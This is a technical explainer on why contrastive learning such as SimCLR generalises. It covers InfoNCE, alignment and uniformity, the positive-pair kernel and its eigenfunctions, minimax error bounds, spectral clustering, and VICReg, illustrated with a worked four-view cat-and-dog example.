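# Invariance and smoothness under data augmentation as an explanation of why contrastive learning generalises

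## Contrastive learning and the invariance explanation

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without labels. The training algorithm makes two randomly altered copies of each input, usually a photograph, and adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar outputs while copies of other inputs get different ones. After this training, a very simple classifier applied to the network's outputs can often sort photographs into the categories people use, and it needs few labelled examples.

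SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made the approach widely known. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier on top of their largest network reached 76.5% accuracy. That matched a standard network trained with labels, although the SimCLR network was four times as wide. When they adjusted the network using 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class, the right class was among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time. Later networks trained without labels do better. The largest of the compact models in *DINOv3* (2025) reaches 90.3% on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the test images, with its weights frozen. (The DINO family also matches views of an image but does not use SimCLR's loss, and the two percentages come from different label sets.)

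One explanation for why contrastive learning generalises is that training finds functions of an image that change little between its augmented copies, and that the labels people care about also change little between those copies.

### One training step, and the test that follows

SimCLR starts each step with a batch of $N$ images. Suppose one is a photograph of a dog. The algorithm randomly alters, or augments, the photograph. It crops a random part, stretches it back to full size, and may also mirror it, shift its colours or blur it. It then augments the original photograph again with new random choices. One result might show the dog's head in greenish light, and the other its hind legs and some grass. Each altered version is called a view, and the two views form a positive pair.

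The encoder $f$, a large network, maps each view to its representation $h$, a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head $g$, maps $h$ to 128 numbers, which the algorithm rescales to a vector $z$ of length 1. Every view is therefore a point on a sphere. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

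The whole batch gives $2N$ views. For view $i$, whose partner is view $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views $k$ in the batch. One of them is the partner $j$, and the remaining $2(N-1)$, which come from other images, serve as negatives. The temperature $\tau$, a positive constant, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. At $\tau = 0.1$, a partner with similarity 0.9 outweighs a negative with similarity 0.5 by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, compared with only 1.5 at $\tau = 1$. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner when picking it out from all the candidates. With a batch of 4,096 images and $\tau = 0.1$, a network that put partners on the same point and all negatives at right angles would have a loss of about 0.3,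 compared with 9.0 for random guessing.

The algorithm averages this loss over all views and takes a small gradient descent step on the weights of $f$ and $g$. Then it draws the next batch.

This loss is a form of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They trained networks to pick out the true continuation of, for example, a speech recording from a set of random alternatives. They also showed that the ideal network's score for a candidate is proportional to the candidate's probability given the context, divided by its probability overall. For pairs of views, this ratio is the positive-pair kernel, the basis of much of the later theory.

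Once training ends, SimCLR discards the projection head and freezes the encoder. The usual test of the encoder is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the entries of $h$ per class and picks the class with the highest sum. Only these weights are trained on labels. The probe can draw only flat boundaries between classes, so if it separates them, the encoder must already have made them linearly separable.

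### What the loss leaves out

The loss formula does not refer to classes. It treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives, just as it does photographs of a dog and a lorry, and pushes them apart. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) note in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* that training only tells individual images apart, yet the classes form separate groups in visualisations of the learned representations. The augmentations do not obviously explain this. As Torralba and Weiss (2026) point out in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, cropping, colour shifts and blur seem to have little to do with recognising objects, and hand-designed features can ignore colour shifts completely. Turning the image grey and normalising its local contrast produces such features, but they are not particularly good for recognition.

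So the invariance explanation needs a careful statement, and that takes a definition. Let $f$ now stand for any function that turns a view into a number. It could be one coordinate of a representation, or a label coded as 0 or 1. Its positive-pair discrepancy is

$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(a) - f(a'))^2\big],$$

the average, over positive pairs $(a, a')$, of the squared difference between its two values. If $D(f)$ is zero, $f$ is invariant: it never changes between views of the same image. If $D(f)$ is small, $f$ is smooth across views. "Small" needs a yardstick, since halving every value of $f$ cuts $D(f)$ to a quarter without changing anything of interest. The natural one is the average squared difference between two unrelated views, which equals twice the variance of $f$.

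Why expect labels to be smooth in this sense? Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, make this their central assumption and give a short argument for it. Let $g(a)$ be a guess at the label from a single view (this $g$ is not the projection head). For a given image, the two views are independent draws, so the average squared difference between their guesses is twice the variance of the guess over that image's views. A variance is never larger than the average squared distance to some other fixed number, and the image's true label is such a number, because the augmentation is chosen without looking at it. Averaging over images gives

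$$D(g) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the label. For a yes-or-no label the inequality is easy to read. If a classifier is right on 95% of single views, two views of the same image get different answers at most 10% of the time.

The bound helps only when the label can be predicted from a single view. If the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe and the augmentation scrambles colour, the best guess from one view has a large error and the bound rules out almost nothing. That guess may even be very smooth, because it is the same uncertain value for every view. Whether a label can be predicted from augmented views depends on the label and the augmentations, and no general argument settles it.

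### Smooth across views is not smooth in pixels

In this field, "smooth" usually means that a small change in the pixels causes a small change in the output. A function can have this property without being smooth across views, and vice versa. A crop or a colour shift alters nearly every pixel, so a function that is smooth across views must give similar outputs despite some very large pixel changes.

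In *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) trained a network on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, some shifted left or right by three or six pixels. When they treated digits as similar if their pixels were close, the network grouped the images into five clusters, one for each shift. When they also paired each digit with its shifted copies, the output no longer depended on the shift, and the network placed digits that looked alike near each other.

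A network can be fairly steady under augmentation and still react strongly to tiny changes. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) attacked ImageNet networks with perturbations designed to cause errors, which changed each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. Under the simplest attack, a network trained with labels fell from 76.7% to 38.2% accuracy, while SimCLR fell from 69.0% to 24.3%, a larger loss both in percentage points and in proportion. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training pushing apart images of the same class, which leaves many images close to a class boundary. Their result for BYOL fits this explanation, since it trains on positive pairs without negatives and lost slightly less in proportion than the network trained with labels. Whatever the cause,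 the invariance explanation concerns only the changes that the augmentations make, so evidence about pixel-level smoothness does not count for or against it.

### Collapse, alignment and uniformity

Smoothness alone cannot explain generalisation, because an encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly invariant, with a positive-pair discrepancy of zero, but useless. A linear probe on top of it predicts the same class for every image, which gives 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet. This failure is known as collapse. InfoNCE prevents it by using negatives, because if all points coincide, the positive cannot be distinguished from the negatives and the loss stays at the value for random guessing.

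Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, made the division of labour exact. They proved that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \cdot z'\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z^-}\, e^{z \cdot z^-/\tau}\Big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the points of a positive pair and $z^-$ is the point of an unrelated view. The gap to this limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. The left-hand term is lowest when partners always coincide, a property they named alignment. The right-hand term is lowest when the points spread evenly over the sphere, provided some encoder can achieve that, and this is uniformity.

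Alignment measures the same thing as the positive-pair discrepancy. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,z \cdot z'$, so the left-hand term equals a constant plus $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ times the discrepancy summed over the coordinates of $z$. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split, showing that the amount by which an encoder's loss exceeds the theoretical minimum is exactly the sum of a penalty for misalignment and a penalty for uneven spread.

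On a finite set of images, though, an encoder cannot achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. Perfect alignment puts all views of one image on a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly, so training has to balance the two. Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a small image benchmark, with different loss weights, temperatures and batch sizes. The best encoders scored well on both properties. When alignment was weighted far above uniformity, the encoder collapsed to a single point. Training directly on the two properties, without InfoNCE, gave 81.2% accuracy, against 80.5% for the best InfoNCE run. On a text task using film reviews, InfoNCE did better, with 77.5% against 73.8% for direct training.

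These experiments compare encoders under nearly the same augmentations, so they don't show whether alignment and uniformity are enough for every choice of augmentations. Zhang and colleagues showed that they are not always enough, by constructing positive pairs for which an encoder achieves both perfectly but the classifier still does no better than chance. To rule out such cases, they assume augmentation overlap, which means that different images of the same class sometimes produce almost identical views.

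Zhao and colleagues describe a family of newer methods that avoid collapse without negatives by testing whether the outputs as a whole follow a chosen spread-out distribution. Their analysis also gives a reason not to treat such methods as interchangeable. Their own test has exactly the same optimal solutions as InfoNCE, but away from the optimum it can favour encoders that keep details specific to one view, which InfoNCE tends to reject.

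A further complication is that the layer people use is much less invariant than the layer the loss acts on. The loss acts on $z$, the output of the projection head, but the probe reads $h$, one stage earlier. Chen and colleagues found that $h$ gives accuracy more than ten points higher. To see why, they added random quarter-turns to the augmentations and trained small networks to recover the rotation from each layer. These networks reached 67.6% accuracy from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%.

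### Where the idea comes from

Chen and colleagues trace the aim of making representations agree under small transformations back to Becker and Hinton in 1992. The contrastive form goes back to Hadsell and colleagues, whose loss pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they are a set distance from each other. They noted that without the pushing, the network could reach zero loss by giving a constant output. In one test they took 972 images of a model aeroplane from many camera angles under six lighting conditions, and counted two images as similar if the camera positions were adjacent, regardless of lighting. The network arranged the images on a cylinder, with the camera's direction running around it and its height running along it, and the arrangement did not reflect lighting.

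The other half of the explanation, that labels are smooth over a network of similar examples, comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty joined examples into a graph with heavier edges between more similar ones. They fixed the known labels and gave every other example the weighted average of its neighbours' values. The graph was the method's weak point. When they based edges on pixel distance to separate handwritten 1s from 2s, the values were so lopsided that the plain method called most digits a "1". They had to correct it with the proportions of the two classes, which they estimated from the labelled examples. Contrastive learning instead builds its graph from augmentations, so two views are neighbours if an augmentation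 can produce both from one image.

### Three claims to test

The invariance explanation is really a chain of three claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Contrastive training produces functions that change little between views. Proofs about which functions minimise the loss bear on this, as do measurements of the positive-pair discrepancy in trained networks.
2. The labels of the downstream task, the one for which people eventually use the representation, also change little between views. This concerns only the data and the augmentations, so researchers can check it by measuring how often views keep their label, and by switching to augmentations that destroy it.
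3. These two facts together account for the accuracy of the probe. The evidence here is the most varied: proofs that bound the probe's error, counterexamples in which invariant representations fail, theories that give the network's architecture a share of the credit, a rival account in which training recovers the hidden factors behind the data, and experiments that weaken or remove the augmentations.

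## Which functions contrastive losses favour: proofs

Alignment and uniformity describe how InfoNCE arranges points on the sphere, but not which functions of a view the arrangement encodes. A network with 128 outputs cannot encode all of them. Johnson and colleagues worked out which functions are best to encode for an idealised learner that has access to the whole data distribution and can represent any similarity function. For such a learner, the augmentations determine an ordering of functions, from those that barely change between views to those that change almost at random, and the best representation of a given size uses the functions that change least.

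The proofs are easier to follow with a small example in which only four views exist. Views 1 and 2 show cats, and views 3 and 4 show dogs. Views 1 and 3 have warm colours, and views 2 and 4 have cool ones. Each image can produce exactly two of these views, each with probability one half. Of all images, 40% produce views 1 and 2, and 40% produce views 3 and 4. The other 20% are ambiguous, with one crop that looks like a cat and another that looks like a dog. The pairs (1,3), (1,4), (2,3) and (2,4) each account for 5% of all images.

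Each view then appears with probability 0.25. If one view of a positive pair is view 1, its partner is view 1 with probability 0.5, view 2 with probability 0.4, and view 3 or view 4 with probability 0.05 each. A view can be paired with itself because the augmentation can make the same choice twice. The other views follow the same pattern.

### Three losses with one optimum

The positive-pair kernel compares these probabilities with chance:

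$$K_+(a,a') = \frac{p_+(a,a')}{p(a)\,p(a')}.$$

Here $p_+(a,a')$ is the probability that a positive pair consists of $a$ and $a'$, and $p(a)$ is the overall frequency of view $a$. In the example, any given partner would appear by chance with probability 0.25, so the kernel is 2 for a view paired with itself, 1.6 for the two views of one class, and 0.2 for a cat view and a dog view.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate is the true partner of a given view (the anchor) is proportional to this ratio. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal InfoNCE score $\exp(z \cdot z'/\tau)$ is therefore proportional to it too. If the anchor is view 1 and the candidates are views 2 and 3, the ideal network gives view 2 a probability of 1.6/1.8, or 89%.

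Multiplying all the scores for one anchor by the same number changes none of these probabilities, so InfoNCE determines the kernel only up to a factor for each anchor. Because similarity is symmetric, two views that can form a positive pair must share the same factor, and so must all views connected by a chain of such pairs. In the example, the ambiguous images link cats to dogs, so all the views share one factor. If the views fell into groups with no positive pairs between them, each group could have its own factor.

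With a logistic loss, the network has a simpler task. It sees either a positive pair or two unrelated views, with equal probability, and guesses which it was. The best possible guess gives odds of $K_+(a,a')$ that the pair is positive. These odds are 1.6 to 1 for views 1 and 2, and 1 to 5 for views 1 and 3.

The third loss comes from HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. For an encoder with output vector $h(a)$ it is

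$$L(h) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{+}\big[h(a)\cdot h(a')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{-}\big[(h(a)\cdot h(a'))^2\big],$$

where the left-hand average runs over positive pairs and the right-hand one over pairs of unrelated views. Completing the square turns it into

$$L(h) = \sum_{a,a'} p(a)\,p(a')\,\big(h(a)\cdot h(a') - K_+(a,a')\big)^2 - \text{const}.$$

This is a least-squares fit of the dot products to the kernel. HaoChen and colleagues arrived at the same fit by starting from the augmentation graph, whose nodes are views and whose edge weights are the probabilities $p_+(a,a')$, and looking for the best low-rank approximation of its (normalised) weight matrix. That matrix is far too large to write down, but the rewritten loss needs only sampled pairs, which any contrastive training run already produces.

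The three losses look different because of what people count as part of the loss. InfoNCE applies an exponential and a temperature to the dot product, but the spectral loss does not. Johnson and colleagues moved the exponential and the temperature into the model, so the learned similarity is $\exp(h(a)\cdot h(a')/\tau)$ for InfoNCE and $h(a)\cdot h(a')$ for the spectral loss. Both similarities have the same target, $K_+$.

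A kernel is a similarity score that equals the dot product of two feature vectors, whether or not those vectors are ever computed. For $K_+$, the vector of a view $a$ has one entry, $p(a \mid z)\sqrt{p(z)}/p(a)$, for each original image $z$. View 1 has nonzero entries for the image types (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4). It shares only type (1,2) with view 2, so their dot product comes entirely from that type and is 1.6, as above. Two views thus count as similar to the extent that the same images could have produced both, regardless of whether they resemble each other in pixels or in meaning.

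### Ordering functions by how much they change

The functions that this kernel favours can be found using a random walk from view to view. At each step, an image is chosen with the probability that it produced the current view, and a new view is drawn from that image. The current and new views form a positive pair. The walk is a Markov chain, meaning that the next view depends only on the current one.

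A function that is smooth across views changes slowly along this walk. The eigenfunctions of the chain are the functions $f_i$ for which averaging over the next step only rescales the value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(a') \mid a\big] = \lambda_i f_i(a).$$

Every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. In the four-view example the chain's transition probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and the eigenfunctions are simple patterns of signs over views 1 to 4:

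| Function | Values on views 1–4 | Eigenvalue | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +, +, +, + | 1 | 0 |
| Class | +, +, −, − | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Colour | +, −, +, − | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Class times colour | +, −, −, + | 0.1 | 1.8 |

We can check the class row from view 1, where the function is +1. The next view is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, so the function's average value at the next view is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For colour, the next view is warm with probability 0.55 and cool with probability 0.45, so the average is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

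The eigenfunctions form a complete set of building blocks. Scaled to average square 1, they are uncorrelated in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = 0$ for $i \neq j$, and any function $g$ of a view is a sum $\sum_i c_i f_i$ with coefficients $c_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i g]$. The positive-pair discrepancy of $g$ then splits into separate contributions. Expanding the square gives

$$D(g) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g(a)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_+[g(a)\,g(a')].$$

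The average of $g^2$ is $\sum_i c_i^2$. Averaging over the partner multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, so the average product is $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. Therefore

$$D(g) = \sum_i (2 - 2\lambda_i)\,c_i^2.$$

Each eigenfunction included in $g$ adds a penalty, which is small when its eigenvalue is near 1. The penalty for the class function is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. A direct count confirms this, since partners have different classes 10% of the time and each such pair contributes a squared difference of 4. The penalty for the colour function is 1.8. The squared difference between two unrelated views averages 2 for either function, so one view gives a lot of information about its partner's class and almost none about its colour.

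A label with a small discrepancy must consist mostly of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues close to 1. A perfectly invariant label can contain only eigenfunctions with eigenvalue exactly 1.

The discussion so far concerns the Markov chain, whereas the losses recover the kernel $K_+$. Johnson and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kernel PCA does the same when only the similarities between points are available. Applied to $K_+$, its components are the chain's eigenfunctions, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and the variance along each one is $\lambda_i$. This is because kernel PCA looks for functions that satisfy $\sum_{a'} K_+(a,a')\,p(a')\,f(a') = \lambda f(a)$. Since $K_+(a,a')\,p(a')$ equals $p(a' \mid a)$, the left side is the average of $f$ over the next step of the chain,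 so the solutions are the chain's eigenfunctions.

The spectral loss doesn't need the extra PCA step. If the encoder has $d$ outputs and reaches the minimum, those outputs are the top $d$ eigenfunctions, scaled by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and possibly rotated. In the example with $d = 2$, the encoder maps every cat view to $(1, 0.89)$ and every dog view to $(1, -0.89)$. The dot products are 1.8 within a class and 0.2 across classes. The true values within a class, 2 and 1.6, are both replaced by their average, so the representation no longer distinguishes colour.

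The result is less direct for InfoNCE. The exponential of a dot product corresponds to infinite-dimensional feature vectors, so the learned kernel is not limited to $d$ eigenfunctions, and extracting them requires kernel PCA after training. Practitioners usually skip this step and train a linear probe on the layer before the projection head, to which the theorem does not apply.

### Why the top of the order is the best choice

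Suppose a representation may contain only $d$ functions, and the downstream task is unknown except that its target $g$ has discrepancy at most $\varepsilon$. If the target were known, one could make it one of the $d$ functions and get zero error. Since it is not, a sensible aim is to make the worst case as good as possible, which is what "minimax" means. Johnson and colleagues proved that the $d$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues do this, and that the worst-case squared error of the best linear predictor is then

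$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}.$$

The proof can be seen as a game in which the learner chooses $d$ functions, an adversary chooses a target within the limit $\varepsilon$, and the learner fits the target as well as possible with a weighted sum of those functions. The error is the part of the target outside the span of the learner's functions. If the learner holds the top $d$ eigenfunctions, the adversary has to build this part from the remaining ones, each of which uses at least $2 - 2\lambda_{d+1}$ of the limit per unit of squared size. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by this amount gives the formula.

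No other choice of $d$ functions has a smaller worst-case error. The top $d+1$ eigenfunctions span $d+1$ dimensions, so whichever $d$ functions the learner picks, some nonzero combination of these eigenfunctions is uncorrelated with all of the learner's functions. The combination's expected squared difference across a positive pair is at most $2 - 2\lambda_{d+1}$ times its mean square. The adversary can therefore scale it to be at least as large as the target it used against the top $d$ eigenfunctions, and the learner's functions can't approximate any part of it.

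In the four-view example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $d = 2$, the learner's best two features are the constant and the class function. The worst target is then a faint colour pattern, and the error is 0.4/1.8, about 0.22. If the learner used the constant and colour instead, the worst target would be the class function at full strength, and the error would be 1.

A target can also mix the patterns. The label "warm-coloured cat", which is 1 for view 1 and 0 for the others, contains equal amounts of all four eigenfunctions and has a discrepancy of 0.25. The representation contains only the constant and the class function, so it can distinguish cats from dogs but not their colours. The best prediction from it is 0.5 for both cat views and 0 for both dog views. Its squared error is 0.125, within the guaranteed bound of 0.139.

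If more than $d$ eigenvalues equal 1, the worst-case error is unbounded for every $d$-dimensional representation, because the adversary can add any multiple of a perfectly invariant function that the representation cannot express, without making the target less invariant. This happens when the augmentations split the views into more than $d$ groups with no links between them, a case that matters for the counterexamples. The theorem also assumes that targets are defined on single views and that these views come from the same distribution in pretraining and in the downstream task. In practice, both the images and the augmentations usually change between the two stages.

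Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, proved a newer version for functions of the original image, where the representation of an image is the average over its views. They measure smoothness relative to the size of the target instead of setting an absolute budget. They call this measure compatibility, and its square is the average eigenvalue of the target's components, weighted by each component's share of the variance. In the cat-and-dog example, where the available eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.1, a squared compatibility of 0.7 means that at least six sevenths of the target's variance lies on class, so a representation that holds only the class function misses at most one seventh. Zhai and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of compatibilities, the top eigenfunctions span the only space that achieves the lowest worst-case error. They also proved, as a converse, that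 for any encoder and any level of compatibility, some target at that level gives an error at least as large as their formula. Low compatibility therefore means that augmentations cannot guarantee good results, although an encoder may still do well on a particular task by luck.

### What the optimum buys with few labels

An approximation result assumes that somebody finds the best weights for the probe, but in reality those weights have to come from a limited number of labelled examples. Johnson and colleagues therefore bound the excess risk, meaning how much worse a trained probe is than the best possible predictor from a view. They measure error by the absolute difference between prediction and label. The probe has $d$ weights, one for each top eigenfunction, and training fits them to $n$ labelled views while keeping the length of the weight vector at or below a limit $R$. On average the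 excess risk is at most

$$\frac{2dR}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{d}\,\big(\lVert\beta^*\rVert - R\big)_+ + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}},$$

where $\beta^*$ holds the coefficients of the best predictor on the top $d$ eigenfunctions, and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The $2dR/\sqrt{n}$ term is the error from learning from a finite sample. It grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of labels. The middle term comes from setting the limit $R$ too low, and disappears once $R$ is at least the length of $\beta^*$. The last term is the square root of the worst-case error from the minimax theorem, and more labels do not reduce it. A larger $d$ lowers $\lambda_{d+1}$ and therefore the last term, but increases the first term. Contrastive pretraining helps when the eigenvalues fall quickly, because a small $d$ is then enough.

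With 1,600 labelled views and $R = 1$, the cat-and-dog example has a learning term of 0.1 at $d = 2$ and a truncation term of 0.47. The true truncation error for the class label is zero, since the class function is one of the two features. The bound is loose because it also has to cover colour-like targets with the same discrepancy. It is even looser at realistic sizes. For 2,048 features and 13,000 labels, about what SimCLR had when it used 1% of ImageNet's labels, the learning term is around 36, while always predicting 0 on labels of ±1 gives an error of 1. The bound therefore explains the direction of the trade-off but not the accuracy measured in practice. HaoChen and colleagues bound a classifier's error directly, using assumptions about how the classes connect in the augmentation graph.

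### Tests on tasks with a known kernel

Nobody can compute $K_+$ for photographs, since that would require knowing the probability of every view under every possible image. Johnson and colleagues built two tasks where $K_+$ can be computed and compared trained networks with the exact answer.

In the simpler task, each "image" is a rectangle on a grid, and a view of it is a random grid point inside the rectangle. Points close together often share a rectangle, so the smoothest functions vary gradually over the grid. Johnson and colleagues trained a small network, which takes a point's coordinates as input, for 12,000 steps under various losses and output heads. The head is the formula that turns two output vectors into a similarity. They then applied kernel PCA to each learned similarity and measured how closely its components matched the true eigenfunctions.

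With enough tuning, different designs gave good matches. A plain dot product worked with the spectral loss, and a SimCLR-style head, which places points on a sphere and applies the exponential, worked with a mixture of InfoNCE and the logistic loss. The learned components also fit the predicted relation, in which a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has discrepancy $2 - 2\lambda$. Untrained networks showed neither property, so the architecture alone does not explain the match. InfoNCE on its own recovered the functions reasonably well but got all the eigenvalues wrong by a common factor, which is the ambiguity the theory predicts.

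Constraints on the head made the results worse. Reducing the sphere from 32 dimensions to 3 blurred the eigenfunctions and broke the relation with discrepancy. Using a plain dot product of fixed-length output vectors, as HaoChen and colleagues do, reduced the number of accurate eigenfunctions and made the eigenvalues too small. A SimCLR-style head without an adjustable overall scale also gave eigenvalues that were far too small. SimCLR itself has no such scale. Under InfoNCE alone, leaving it out does not change the loss, but it means that one cannot read the true eigenvalues off a standard model.

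The other task uses 512 images of each handwritten digit from MNIST. The augmentation slightly shifts, rotates and blurs an image, then keeps only $k$ randomly sampled pixel positions, favouring bright pixels. With $k = 10$, a view could have come from several digits, while with $k = 50$ the digit is usually clear. Keeping fewer pixels is therefore a stronger augmentation and makes the views of different images overlap more.

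As $k$ rose, the trained networks recovered fewer eigenfunctions. This is partly because weak augmentations push many eigenvalues close to 1, and kernel PCA struggles to separate components with nearly equal eigenvalues. Even two runs on the exact kernel, with different random samples, gave different later components. But the learned similarities did worse than these runs, and at weak augmentation some of them departed from the predicted relation between eigenvalue and discrepancy.

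Johnson and colleagues also used the digits to test how much recovery helps classification. They trained linear classifiers on 160 labelled views, 16 per digit, and tested them on 1,700 others. The percentages are error rates, and random guessing gives 90%.

| Features for the classifier | $k = 10$ | $k = 20$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components of the exact kernel | 56.4% | 38.4% | 17.8% |
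| Components of a learned dot-product kernel | 58.9% | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Components of a learned SimCLR-style kernel | 59.4% | 40.1% | 42.1% |
| Layer before the head, same SimCLR-style network | 56.1% | 37.1% | 22.9% |

With a strong augmentation the choice of features hardly matters, because ten dots do not identify a digit, and differences of a point or two are within the noise of such a small test. At $k = 50$ the differences are large. The exact eigenfunctions do best, as the theory predicts, and the components of the SimCLR-style kernel have more than twice their error. Yet the layer before the head in the same network does nearly as well as the exact eigenfunctions. The network did not recover the kernel accurately at its output, so accurate recovery cannot explain this layer's quality. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the network's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some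 functions, may be responsible.

### Spectral clustering and losses without negatives

Spectral clustering, a much older method, uses the same mathematics. It takes a graph of similar items, computes the functions that vary most slowly over the graph, and uses their values as coordinates, which places tightly connected items close together. The eigenfunctions above are these slowly varying functions on the augmentation graph, up to a rescaling by the frequency of each view. HaoChen and colleagues therefore describe contrastive learning as spectral clustering in which a neural network computes the coordinates and can also compute them for views it has never seen.

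Their result uses the spectral loss, which people seldom train with. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, addressed InfoNCE itself. Take a finite set of $n$ items with a symmetric graph whose edge weight $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that the augmentation pairs items $i$ and $j$. They proved that SimCLR on the full set is equivalent to minimising

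$$\operatorname{tr}\big(Z^\top L(\pi)\, Z\big) + \log R(Z),$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the output points and $L(\pi)$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that turns the trace into a sum of squared distances between points weighted by their edges. The trace is therefore the positive-pair discrepancy in another notation, and $R(Z)$ is a repulsion term that is large when all points coincide. Tan and colleagues count any objective of this shape as spectral clustering, whatever its repulsion term. The classical method instead requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated and of equal variance, and it is this requirement that makes the eigenvectors the solution. So their theorem is a graph version of the balance between alignment and uniformity, and it gives no formula for the resulting functions.

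Losses without negatives come closer to the classical method. VICReg (variance, invariance and covariance regularisation) pulls positive pairs together and prevents collapse with two penalties, one for output dimensions that vary too little and one for correlated dimensions. Balestriero and LeCun (2022) showed in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* that its invariance term is again the trace above, up to a constant. If training satisfies the variance and covariance conditions exactly, VICReg solves the same problem as Laplacian eigenmaps, a standard form of spectral embedding, and its outputs are the smoothest non-constant functions on the graph. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for the population and with the same conditions imposed exactly, the non-contrastive loss and the spectral contrastive loss have the same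 optimum, the span of the top $d$ eigenfunctions apart from the constant. Using negatives therefore does not determine which functions a method favours, at least at the optimum.

In practice, VICReg imposes its conditions as penalties, so the solution depends on their weights. Balestriero and LeCun solved a slightly altered version, with a squared penalty on the variance, and found that only the ratio of the invariance weight to the variance weight affects the solution. Directions that change between views survive in the output when this ratio is small, but shrink and eventually disappear as it grows. In the cat-and-dog example, colour would survive under a weak invariance term and vanish under a strong one, and class would be favoured over colour in either case. For SimCLR, their analysis yields a representation with no more independent directions than the graph has. The explicit solution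 replaces the cross-entropy in InfoNCE with a squared-error comparison of graphs. They conclude that VICReg with a small invariance weight is the safer choice if the positive pairs do not suit the downstream task.

### From the population optimum to a trained network

The theorems describe the functions that minimise a loss averaged over all possible images, when any function is allowed. Training a real network differs from this setting in several ways, and a proof about the minimum cannot show how much each difference matters.

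A network may be unable to represent the optimum, and HaoChen and colleagues explicitly assume that some network in the chosen family reaches the global minimum. The standard SimCLR head cannot in general do so exactly. Its outputs lie on a sphere, so every point has the same similarity to itself, but $K_+(a,a)$ is larger for a view that identifies its source image than for one that could come from many images. The exponential is also never zero, as it would need to be for two views that no image can produce together, where $K_+$ is exactly zero.

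Gradient descent may also stop at a point other than the optimum. Balestriero and LeCun found that their version of VICReg has many local minima built from the wrong eigenvectors, although gradient descent reached the best minimum in small simulations. Zhai and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to the optimum on a simple dataset, a table of abalone measurements. They defined positive pairs by nearest neighbours instead of augmentations, which let them compute the top 128 eigenfunctions exactly, and trained networks of many sizes with VICReg. At the best widths and depths, a standard measure of agreement between the learned and exact functions reached 0.9 out of 1. Larger networks did worse. With three hidden layers, agreement peaked at a width of 512, even though a wider network can represent everything a narrower one can. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks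 were harder to optimise in the same number of steps.

The gap between the training set and the population is a more fundamental problem. Two training photographs almost never produce the same view, so the graph built from the training set alone has a separate component for each photograph. Every function that is constant on each component has eigenvalue 1. These include the function that separates cats from dogs and a function that assigns photographs to two groups by coin flip, so ranking functions by smoothness does not distinguish them. HaoChen and colleagues avoid this by defining the graph on the whole population of natural images, in which, they argue, chains of similar images connect members of a class. The learner has no access to that graph, so their proof relies on limits to the complexity of the network family to get from the training loss to the population loss. The argument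 therefore depends on the network family, even though the theorem about the optimum does not mention the network's architecture.

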